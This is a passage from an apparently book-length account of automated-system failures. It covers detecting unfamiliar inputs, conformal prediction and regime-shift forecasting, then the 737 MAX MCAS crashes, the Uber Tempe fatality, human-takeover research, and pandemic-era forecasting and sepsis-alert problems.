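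Early attempts to detect unfamiliar inputs worked poorly. Hein and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object, including cats and lorries. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of those objects and 80% on photographs of house numbers. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the new object photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. The researchers then retrained the network to assign equal probability to all ten kinds of object when shown noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. This cut the share of house numbers accepted to 12% without reducing accuracy. But for photographs of other everyday objects, which look much more like the training photographs, the share fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%.

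Detection can also fail with a seemingly more direct approach, modeling what ordinary inputs look like. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that such models, when trained on photographs of objects, assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to photographs of objects. In 2021 Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag previously unseen random noise.

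Those figures are out of date, but unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones are still hard to detect. Yucen Lily Li, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues argued in 2025 that many popular detectors measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them, and an aeroplane may score as strongly dog-like on those features. Low confidence is not a reliable sign of unfamiliarity either, because a network can be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a cat even though cats are familiar to it. The researchers found that larger models and more data did not solve this problem.

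Researchers have also disagreed about ensembles, groups of models trained separately on the same data. Hein and colleagues judged them useful for calibrating confidence on ordinary inputs but not for detecting unfamiliar ones, whereas D'Amour and colleagues cited later evidence that ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs well. Disagreement among the models is a good reason to stop, but agreement is weaker evidence that the output is right. The models can fail together on inputs that are difficult for all of them, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did, and they also share their training data.

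### How rare inputs produce false alarms

A good detector can still be nearly useless if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Let r be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of ordinary inputs that set it off. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. In a million inputs, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar ones, so about 1 flag in 500 is correct.

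For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. If two detectors made independent errors, requiring both to agree would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25%. About 1 alarm in 29 would then be real, though the pair would catch only 90% of unfamiliar inputs. Detectors built from the same data will probably do worse.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore alarms, as has happened with sepsis alerts in hospitals. The Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings with one click had a similar problem. The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does when an alarm goes off. A warehouse can hold 5% of its orders for an hour without much harm, but a car that brakes for 5% of camera frames is undrivable and endangers the car behind it.

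### Abstaining below a confidence level

An automated system can also decline to act and use its fallback. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in 1970. Let e be the cost of a wrong action, c the cost of asking a person, and p the probability that the action is right. Acting is cheaper on average when (1 − p) × e is less than c, which is to say when

p > 1 − c/e.

If a wrong order costs $100 and a buyer's time costs $5, the program should act only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. If the wrong order could cost $10,000, the threshold rises to 99.95%.

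The rule requires calibrated probabilities. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Researchers can check calibration on ordinary inputs at moderate confidence, but a claim of 99.95% confidence is much harder to confirm. By the rule of three, it would take about 6,000 consecutive decisions without an error. Calibration on ordinary inputs also does not show that a model is calibrated on unfamiliar ones, where a ReLU network's confidence may be highest.

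Abstention also burdens people more during a crisis, because a system that abstains whenever conditions change, as the one in *Available Guardrails* did, then sends them most of its work.

### Conformal prediction intervals

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed from the late 1990s, puts a range around a forecast without assuming a bell curve or that the model is any good. In its simplest form, an engineer sets aside n past cases that the model did not train on and records the absolute error of the forecast on each. For a chance α of missing, the engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

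k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q. The interval for a new case is the forecast plus or minus q. With 99 past weeks and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error was 60 bottles and next week's forecast is 700, the interval runs from 640 to 760.

The interval is guaranteed to contain the outcome with probability at least 1 − α if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Exchangeability makes the new error equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 when it is ranked with the n old errors, with ties broken at random. The new error is at most q whenever its rank is k or lower, so it is at most q with probability at least k/(n + 1), and k was chosen to make this at least 1 − α.

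The coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, so it has limited value for rare ones. If 2% of weeks are heatwaves, a 90% interval can miss every heatwave and still cover 90% of weeks overall. A stricter interval needs more data. Since k cannot exceed n, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 past cases.

A change in conditions breaks exchangeability, and coverage can then fall even though the intervals look the same. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution. If their spread doubles, an interval built for 90% coverage contains the outcome only 59% of the time. If the spread stays the same but the forecasts become three standard deviations too low, coverage drops to 9%.

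Statisticians have partial repairs. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee when only the inputs change, by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new inputs. This requires a good estimate of how much more common those inputs have become, and it does not help when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the interval after each result. If α is the target miss rate and α_t the rate used at step t, the next rate is

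α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches α whatever the data do. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers the rate to 0.055, a second to 0.01 and a third below zero, which makes the interval infinite. A warehouse that refers infinitely wide forecasts to its buyer would stop ordering automatically at that point, after three bad orders. That may be tolerable for bottled drinks, but the method offers little protection where the first error does most of the damage.

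### Why the timing of a crisis is hard to include

A forecaster can include bad periods in its training and still be wrong about how many lie ahead. In a June 2026 preprint, the independent researcher Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, isolated this part of the error. Suppose the world is either calm or in crisis, and a model's error rates in the two states are R₀ and R₁. If crises make up a share π of the training data and a share φ of the future, its error rates in the two periods are

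(1 − π)R₀ + πR₁ and (1 − φ)R₀ + φR₁.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the extra error in use:

(φ − π)(R₁ − R₀).

If a model is wrong on 46% of calm days and 52% of crisis days, its overall error rate rises by 2.4 percentage points when crises go from 20% of days in the training data to 60% in use. There is no increase if the training data contain the same share of crises as the period of use, or if the model is equally accurate on both kinds of day.

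Since R₁ − R₀ varies from model to model, Poudel replaced it with a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two states apart, and called the result a penalty. The tests used 25 years of prices for ten share indices. Poudel trained five kinds of model on eight years of data at a time to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then compared the penalty with the extra error over the following two years. When the penalty used the actual share of crisis days in those two years, its rank correlation with the extra error across 84 periods was 0.729. When it used only the training data, the correlation was 0.084, statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though crises were easy to recognise from market data once they had begun.

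Crises are hard to forecast because they begin rarely. If a market enters one every 500 trading days on average, an eight-year record contains about four beginnings, and two or six would not be surprising. Even a forecaster who knew the true rate could not tell from it whether a crisis would begin in the next two years, because a calm market would have a 36% chance of getting through them without one.

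Both correlations need some caution. The extra error in the test was calculated from the same difference in crisis shares that appears in the penalty, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. The version based on training data may also have been tested unfairly, because it used the chance of entering a crisis the next day in place of the share of crisis days over two years. A better estimator might beat 0.084, though it would face the same shortage of examples. Poudel's lower bound is better supported. If the training data contain only calm days, they would be identical under two kinds of crisis that call for opposite predictions, so no method can prepare for both, however many calm days it has.

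Some newer forecasting models are designed to recognise changes in uncertainty instead of predicting when they will come. *DeRegiME* (Wood, Zohren and Roberts, 2026) describes a model that learns several recurring patterns of error, such as calm and turbulent, and blends them for each point in the forecast. On ten benchmarks, it improved a score for the whole predicted distribution by 20.3% over the strongest comparable model but reduced squared error by only 4.7%, so most of the gain was in describing the uncertainty. The model learns its patterns from past data, so it has none for a kind of turbulence absent from that data.

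### Forecast benchmarks and stress tests

Since about 2023, companies and universities have built time-series foundation models, which learn from huge collections of data and can then forecast a new series without further training. Amazon reported in October 2025 that its Chronos-2 model led several public benchmarks, which rank models by their average error on held-out data. These averages may make foundation models look more accurate than they are, because public test data can also end up in their training data, which outsiders often cannot inspect.

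Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, argue that average error is also the wrong thing to measure. Their example is the storm that struck Texas in February 2021, when heating demand reached a record, power plants froze, and sensors failed together. Forecasting models that had done well in testing had to make predictions under all these conditions at once. The usual robustness tests, which add random noise or delete readings at random, don't include events that build up and fade or failures that spread from one part of a system to another. They also miss cases in which each reading looks normal but the relation between readings does not.

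Zhao and colleagues propose building each test from a real series and a described event with adjustable settings. A tester might take a summer of electricity demand, add a heatwave that raises the peak by 30%, and make a fifth of the sensors fail on the second day. Raising one setting at a time would show at what level the forecast becomes unusable and which part of the event causes the failure. Because the tester creates the event at test time, a model cannot have memorised it, even if it has seen the original series.

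Zhao and colleagues consider the objection that real disasters are better tests than invented ones. They reply that there are too few real disasters to test against, and that an invented event is valid if it keeps the structure of real ones. This is reasonable if the tester understands that structure, as engineers often do for power grids. It is harder to see how anyone would have checked an invented version of August 2007, when the funds involved did not know each other's holdings. Another objection is that developers will tune their models to the published settings, so Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping some combinations of settings secret.

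Their paper contains no experiments, and they describe how foundation models behave under structured failures as largely unknown.

### Whether more data is enough

On the most optimistic view, larger models and more data will shrink the problem, because an event is unfamiliar only to a model that has seen nothing like it. There is good evidence for this in image recognition. In 2021 OpenAI compared CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, with an older network that had the same 76.2% accuracy on a standard set of photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP was right 60% of the time and the older network 25%. Alex Fang and colleagues later traced most of this advantage to the diversity of the training images. This supports the case for more data, but also suggests that much of the gain comes from making unfamiliar inputs familiar. Zhao and colleagues object that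 the failures that matter most are unlike anything in past data. Their objection also applies to stress tests, because somebody has to imagine each scenario, although combining settings can produce events nobody had in mind.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that systems need to be more robust than people. The 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic overwhelmed human institutions, they note, and they expect larger and more closely connected systems to produce worse extremes. They also noted that cars trained on petabytes of driving data still could not handle every stop sign, such as one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. The driving evidence dates from 2021, before robotaxi fleets reached their present size, and the argument from crises relies on two examples. Still, that argument shows a weakness in judging a system only by whether a competent person would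 have refused its action, because a competent person may approve a disastrous action in a situation nobody has faced before.

More data would not correct every error of this kind. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that rare disasters can also occur in an unchanging world, because people misjudge how likely or how severe an event is. For example, $5 insurance against a 1% chance of losing $1,000 is worth buying because the expected loss is $10, but someone who rounds 1% down to zero will refuse it. Lee and colleagues prove that such distortions are harmless in some very simple problems, including any with a single decision and a fixed payoff for each choice. In a problem with three possible states and two steps, the distortions can make the wrong plan look best. The proof does not measure how common this error is.

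Their main real example, the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed in 2008, is weak. They argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed in its last 72 hours, but a bank depends on its lenders' confidence, so that change was itself a change in the bank's circumstances. Value-at-risk is a better example, because a bank that assumed a bell curve would badly underestimate the chance of extreme losses even if the market never changed. The costs of errors are a separate matter, because people set them. A forecaster trained to minimise average error gives equal weight to a surplus bottle and a missed sale, however much data it receives.

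Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, conclude from the same mathematics that disasters of this kind are inevitable in complex settings, and that systems should therefore improve with each shock, a property they call antifragility. This goes further than the proof, which shows only that a harmful misjudgement can be constructed. Their practical advice, which does not depend on that conclusion, is to expose systems to rare events in simulations or small trials, where failures are recoverable, while keeping the usual safeguards. As evidence that this can work, they cite language benchmarks in which people repeatedly searched for a model's mistakes and added them to its training.

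Learning from a shock also requires drawing the right lesson from it, which Knight Capital did not do after its smaller trading error in 2011.

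## Aircraft and test cars that relied on a person to intervene, 2018–2019

Designers of automated systems often expect a person to step in when the system meets a situation it cannot handle. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why that person may struggle to do so. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but also used examples from aircraft.

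Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who then gets little practice. Manual skills fade without use, so a former expert may be a beginner again by the time the system fails, and handling a failure usually takes more skill than normal operation. People who control a plant by hand may arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it is doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act on whatever is visible at that moment and may make things worse, as Knight Capital's staff did in 2012.

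Watching for failures is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

It follows from her argument that people will take over less skilfully than someone already in control, and that they will watch least carefully when the automation seldom fails. She also proposed a rule for designers based on how much time a failure leaves. If it leaves several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If it leaves only a few seconds and comes without warning, the response must be automatic. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. For failures in between, operators can gain time with responses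 they have practised often in a realistic simulator.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS could lower the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

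MCAS used the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, to measure how high the nose was. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer for about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also moved the stabilizer. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. Boeing limited each activation to about 2.5 degrees but did not limit the total, a gap like the one in Citigroup's London limits.

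Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and begin correcting it within three seconds, first by pulling back on the control column and then by using the trim switches. If that was not enough, they could follow an existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer and cut power to its motor. A congressional inquiry later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless left MCAS out of the manual it gave to airline pilots.

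### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the stabilizer motor and completed the flight. Afterwards, the captain reported faulty speed and altitude readings but did not mention the stabilizer. According to the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, nobody fixed the fault after this incomplete entry.

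The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft on flight 610. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Regulators then ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's written instructions on how to respond, but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Ethiopian Airlines had distributed the instructions by 10 March 2019, when its flight 302 left Addis Ababa. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) traced the flight second by second in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

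Just after take-off, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one never exceeded 15.3. The captain's stick shaker began vibrating his control column to warn of a stall. At 05:40:00, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS began pushing the nose down for the first time, moving the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds. The captain pulled on the column with a force of about 90 pounds. He first used the trim switches 14 seconds after the push began, for only two seconds, which recovered 0.2 units.

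Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again. This time the captain trimmed it up for nine seconds and brought the stabilizer back to 2.3 units. The first officer twice suggested cutting power to the motor, and the crew apparently did so at about 05:40:38. MCAS issued a third command, but the stabilizer did not move.

The crew used the correct switches to turn off the stabilizer motor 38 seconds after MCAS first pushed the nose down, but the stabilizer was still far below its take-off setting of 5.6 units. They could then move it only by turning a wheel by hand, and the aircraft's high speed made the wheel very stiff. The first officer tried it and said it was not working. Both pilots pulled on their columns, and the nose dropped whenever only one of them was pulling. About two and a half minutes later, they briefly used the electric trim again, which required the motor to be on. Five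 seconds after their last input, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The recording ended at 05:43:44, exactly five minutes after the sensor failed. All 157 people on board died.

### Disagreement over the crews and maintenance

The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019), including Boeing's design, maintenance and the crew's actions. The Ethiopian report gave MCAS and the faulty sensor reading as the probable cause and did not include the crew. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) took the unusual step of publishing its objections itself because the Ethiopian report had left them out.

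The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. Reducing engine power would have kept the speed down, and trimming the nose up before cutting power to the trim motor would have left the pilots less force to overcome on the controls. The NTSB said that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. It attributed the sensor failure to a bird strike, while Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault.

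The Ethiopian timeline supports a good defence of the crew. The false reading had also corrupted the captain's speed display, and the software calculated a minimum safe speed above the aircraft's maximum of 340 knots. The stick shaker was warning of a stall while another alarm was warning of excessive speed. The automatic throttle had stopped receiving valid commands, but the crew received no alert about it. Boeing's instructions mentioned trimming before using the cutout switches only in a note, as something pilots could do. In 2019 the NTSB itself had criticised Boeing for testing pilots' responses to MCAS without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

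The Ethiopian and American investigators each had a possible bias, because Ethiopia's government owned the airline and the NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft. France, the home of Boeing's rival Airbus, had no such reason to defend Boeing. Yet *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the accident page of the French investigator BEA, lists inappropriate crew actions as well as sensor damage and MCAS. The NTSB was therefore probably right that the crew could have done better. But only one of the three crews that faced this fault in service landed, so Boeing could not reasonably count on pilots as a safeguard.

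### The redesigned software

Boeing described its changes to MCAS in October 2019. The system would activate only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots would always be able to overpower it with the control column. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. US regulators required simulator training before pilots could fly it again.

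Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong but not which one, so the new software turns MCAS off when they disagree. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The comparison does not help if both sensors fail in the same way. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus froze, and its computers pushed the nose down until the crew disabled part of the system. The limits on MCAS are meant to keep the aircraft controllable even if both of its sensors fail in the same way, and they do not depend on how quickly a pilot identifies the problem.

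### The Uber test car in Tempe

Uber also relied on a person to correct the software in its self-driving test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, seven months before the Lion Air crash, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour with an operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software's classification of what it had detected changed.

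| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
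| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and the usual goal of objects of its type. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and predicted that they would stay still. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software never kept enough of her path to predict that she would keep crossing.

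Uber also had not designed the software to assign pedestrians away from crosswalks the goal of crossing the road. The software could still have predicted a crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber knew about this hazard and used motorised dummies to train operators for it.

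The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. No sound alerted the operator when this delay began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

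The car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the one-second delay. Such a delay is a reasonable response to false alarms if something else can stop the car in the meantime. Even without the delay, Uber's other limits would have prevented a stop. The software could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 miles an hour instead of 39. Uber later raised this limit to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 miles an hour. A car braking immediately at the full rate that police measured on that road, 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity, could have stopped in about 21 metres.

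The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but an independent British test also found that the system either avoided a dummy or slowed the car significantly.

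### The operator's time to respond

The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on another phone.

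An attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg when the car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. It estimated that two to four seconds were available to notice her and respond. Earlier in the trip, the operator took three seconds to take over after an audible alert. In the crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

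The NTSB blamed some of the operator's inattention on complacency, which tends to increase when automation rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars, leaving nobody beside her to notice the hazard or the phone. A camera recorded her, but Uber could not show that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. When it did check operators' recordings, it found that 18 people had broken its phone policy within about ten months.

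Uber later put a second person back in its cars and installed a camera that raises an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also changed the software so that it keeps an object's past path after reclassifying it and accounts for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### Experiments on taking over

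Experiments support the prediction that people watch reliable automation less carefully. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to do two tasks by hand while software monitored for engine faults. People caught 82% of the faults the software missed when the software's reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant.

In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average, but the average ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds across groups and conditions. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or another device, and faster when they got a sound or vibration alert or had already practised a takeover. Most were in simulators and probably expected something to happen, so drivers on real roads may be slower. These times also cover only how long drivers took to touch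 the controls. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

Making people watch the road may not be enough to prevent crashes. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, then put an obstacle in its path. Twenty-one hit it even though they were watching the road and could see it, so Uber's new camera would not have detected a problem. Some said afterwards that they had expected the car to avoid it.

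Bainbridge's claim about fading manual skills has weaker support. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. These results are consistent with her warning about lost knowledge, and with Ethiopian 302, where the captain pulled hard on the column but took longer to counter the stabilizer. They also suggest that practising hand-flying would not sufficiently prepare pilots for a failure like the one involving MCAS.

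People also prevent accidents that never appear in records. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers treat variation in human performance as a fault to control, although training, procedures and automation would not work without it. The Lion Air crew that landed safely supports this, because they found a way to keep flying despite a fault in a system nobody had told them about. But they had time and a third pilot to help. Remote staff who advise driverless cars can be useful for the same reason if the car can wait safely for an answer, but a person can do little in a fifth of a second.

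### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failures, even when they had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company that built it. Her main examples were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009.

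The Tempe case fits her description well. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator had a simple duty to watch the road, and she had been trained for hazards like this one. Complacency explains why an operator's attention might drift, but it does not fully excuse streaming a television show. Blaming only Uber would ignore a choice she could have made differently. Still, most of the NTSB's findings about how the crash happened concerned Uber, and the agency recommended changes to the company and its regulators.

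The 737 MAX fits Elish's claim less well. Some early commentary blamed the pilots, but regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a Boeing pilot who had dealt with regulators, and a jury acquitted him. In the Knight Capital and Citigroup cases, regulators likewise fined the companies, not the technician or the trader whose mistakes had started the losses. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. A fair test would compare who had control with who was penalized across many accidents, including those in which the operator escaped blame.

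## Forecasts and prices in the pandemic, 2020–2021

Within a few weeks in March 2020, people in much of the world changed how they shopped, travelled and used hospitals. Forecasting models in unrelated industries had all been trained on data from earlier years, so many went wrong at the same time, although they shared no code or owner. Oil and house prices then moved in ways that some firms had ruled out or thought too unlikely to plan for.

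### Grocery forecasts in spring 2020

Instacart, an American company whose workers collect groceries for customers, uses a model to predict whether each product will be on the shelf at a particular store. If an item gets a low score, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement. According to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), the company's measure of how well this worked fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020. The model had learned from weeks of ordinary shopping, but customers were now clearing the shelves of toilet paper, wipes and eggs.

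Instacart cut the model's training data from several weeks to at most ten days, and recalculated its scores every hour instead of every three hours. By June the measure was back to about 85%. A shorter record reflects changes sooner but contains less data. If shopping habits change overnight, then a week later only a quarter of a four-week record comes from the new conditions, compared with 70% of a ten-day record. The ten-day record also has 64% fewer observations, which makes the random error in an average about 1.7 times as large.

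The model may not have caused all of the fall to 61%. VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems* describes a drop of nearly 30% in the ordered items that workers found. Bare shelves would cause some of that drop even with a good forecast, because customers can ignore a suggested replacement. But Instacart later wrote that its model had trouble keeping up, which widened the gap between predicted and actual availability.

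People also stepped in with simple rules. Instacart built a tool that let retailers cap how many of an item a customer could order, and was soon tracking these caps across more than 25,000 stores. To restock household staples and medical supplies, Amazon stopped accepting most other goods into its US and European warehouses from 17 March to 5 April. In May, *MIT Technology Review* reported that an Indian sauce maker had to call in consultants when bulk orders threw off the forecasts behind its automated ordering.

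Amazon's rule was crude, and it hurt merchants who sold other goods through its warehouses. But it took into account that customers needed soap more urgently than books, which past sales did not show. It also avoided treating the March surge as permanent, which would have led to exaggerated orders to suppliers through the bullwhip effect. Few companies published accuracy figures like Instacart's. Other firms may have done worse, since a company is more likely to discuss the damage once it has repaired its model.

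### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at more than half of American hospitals, released a model to warn of sepsis. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is above a threshold. A nurse or doctor decides on treatment, but the alerts go out without anyone's approval, and each one takes up staff time.

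Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model before outsiders had tested it properly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores against the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays.

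Epic's sepsis model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At an alert threshold of 6, Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

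Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis and when it considered the condition to have begun. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated them from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after staff had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the useful one.

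Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a threshold suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also said the study had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The threshold objection does little to defend the model, because a higher threshold would have missed even more cases and the AUC covers every threshold. The tuning objection is stronger, because fitting the model to local patients could have improved how it ranked them.

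The company told TechTarget that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These were the patients it flagged who had not received antibiotics in time. If the alerts had led to treatment, these patients would have benefited, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each one.

Later work suggested that the model's scores partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they suspect an infection. In a second Michigan study, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. When they used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, it did no better than a coin toss, according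 to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

A weak predictor can still help in the right setting. In a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, patients whose doctors could see the model's warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Pharmacists also received the warnings, so some of the benefit may have come from a second person being ready to act.

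### Sepsis alerts in the first wave

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted a sepsis model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. They aligned the data from hospitals in four health systems by the date of each system's first COVID-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
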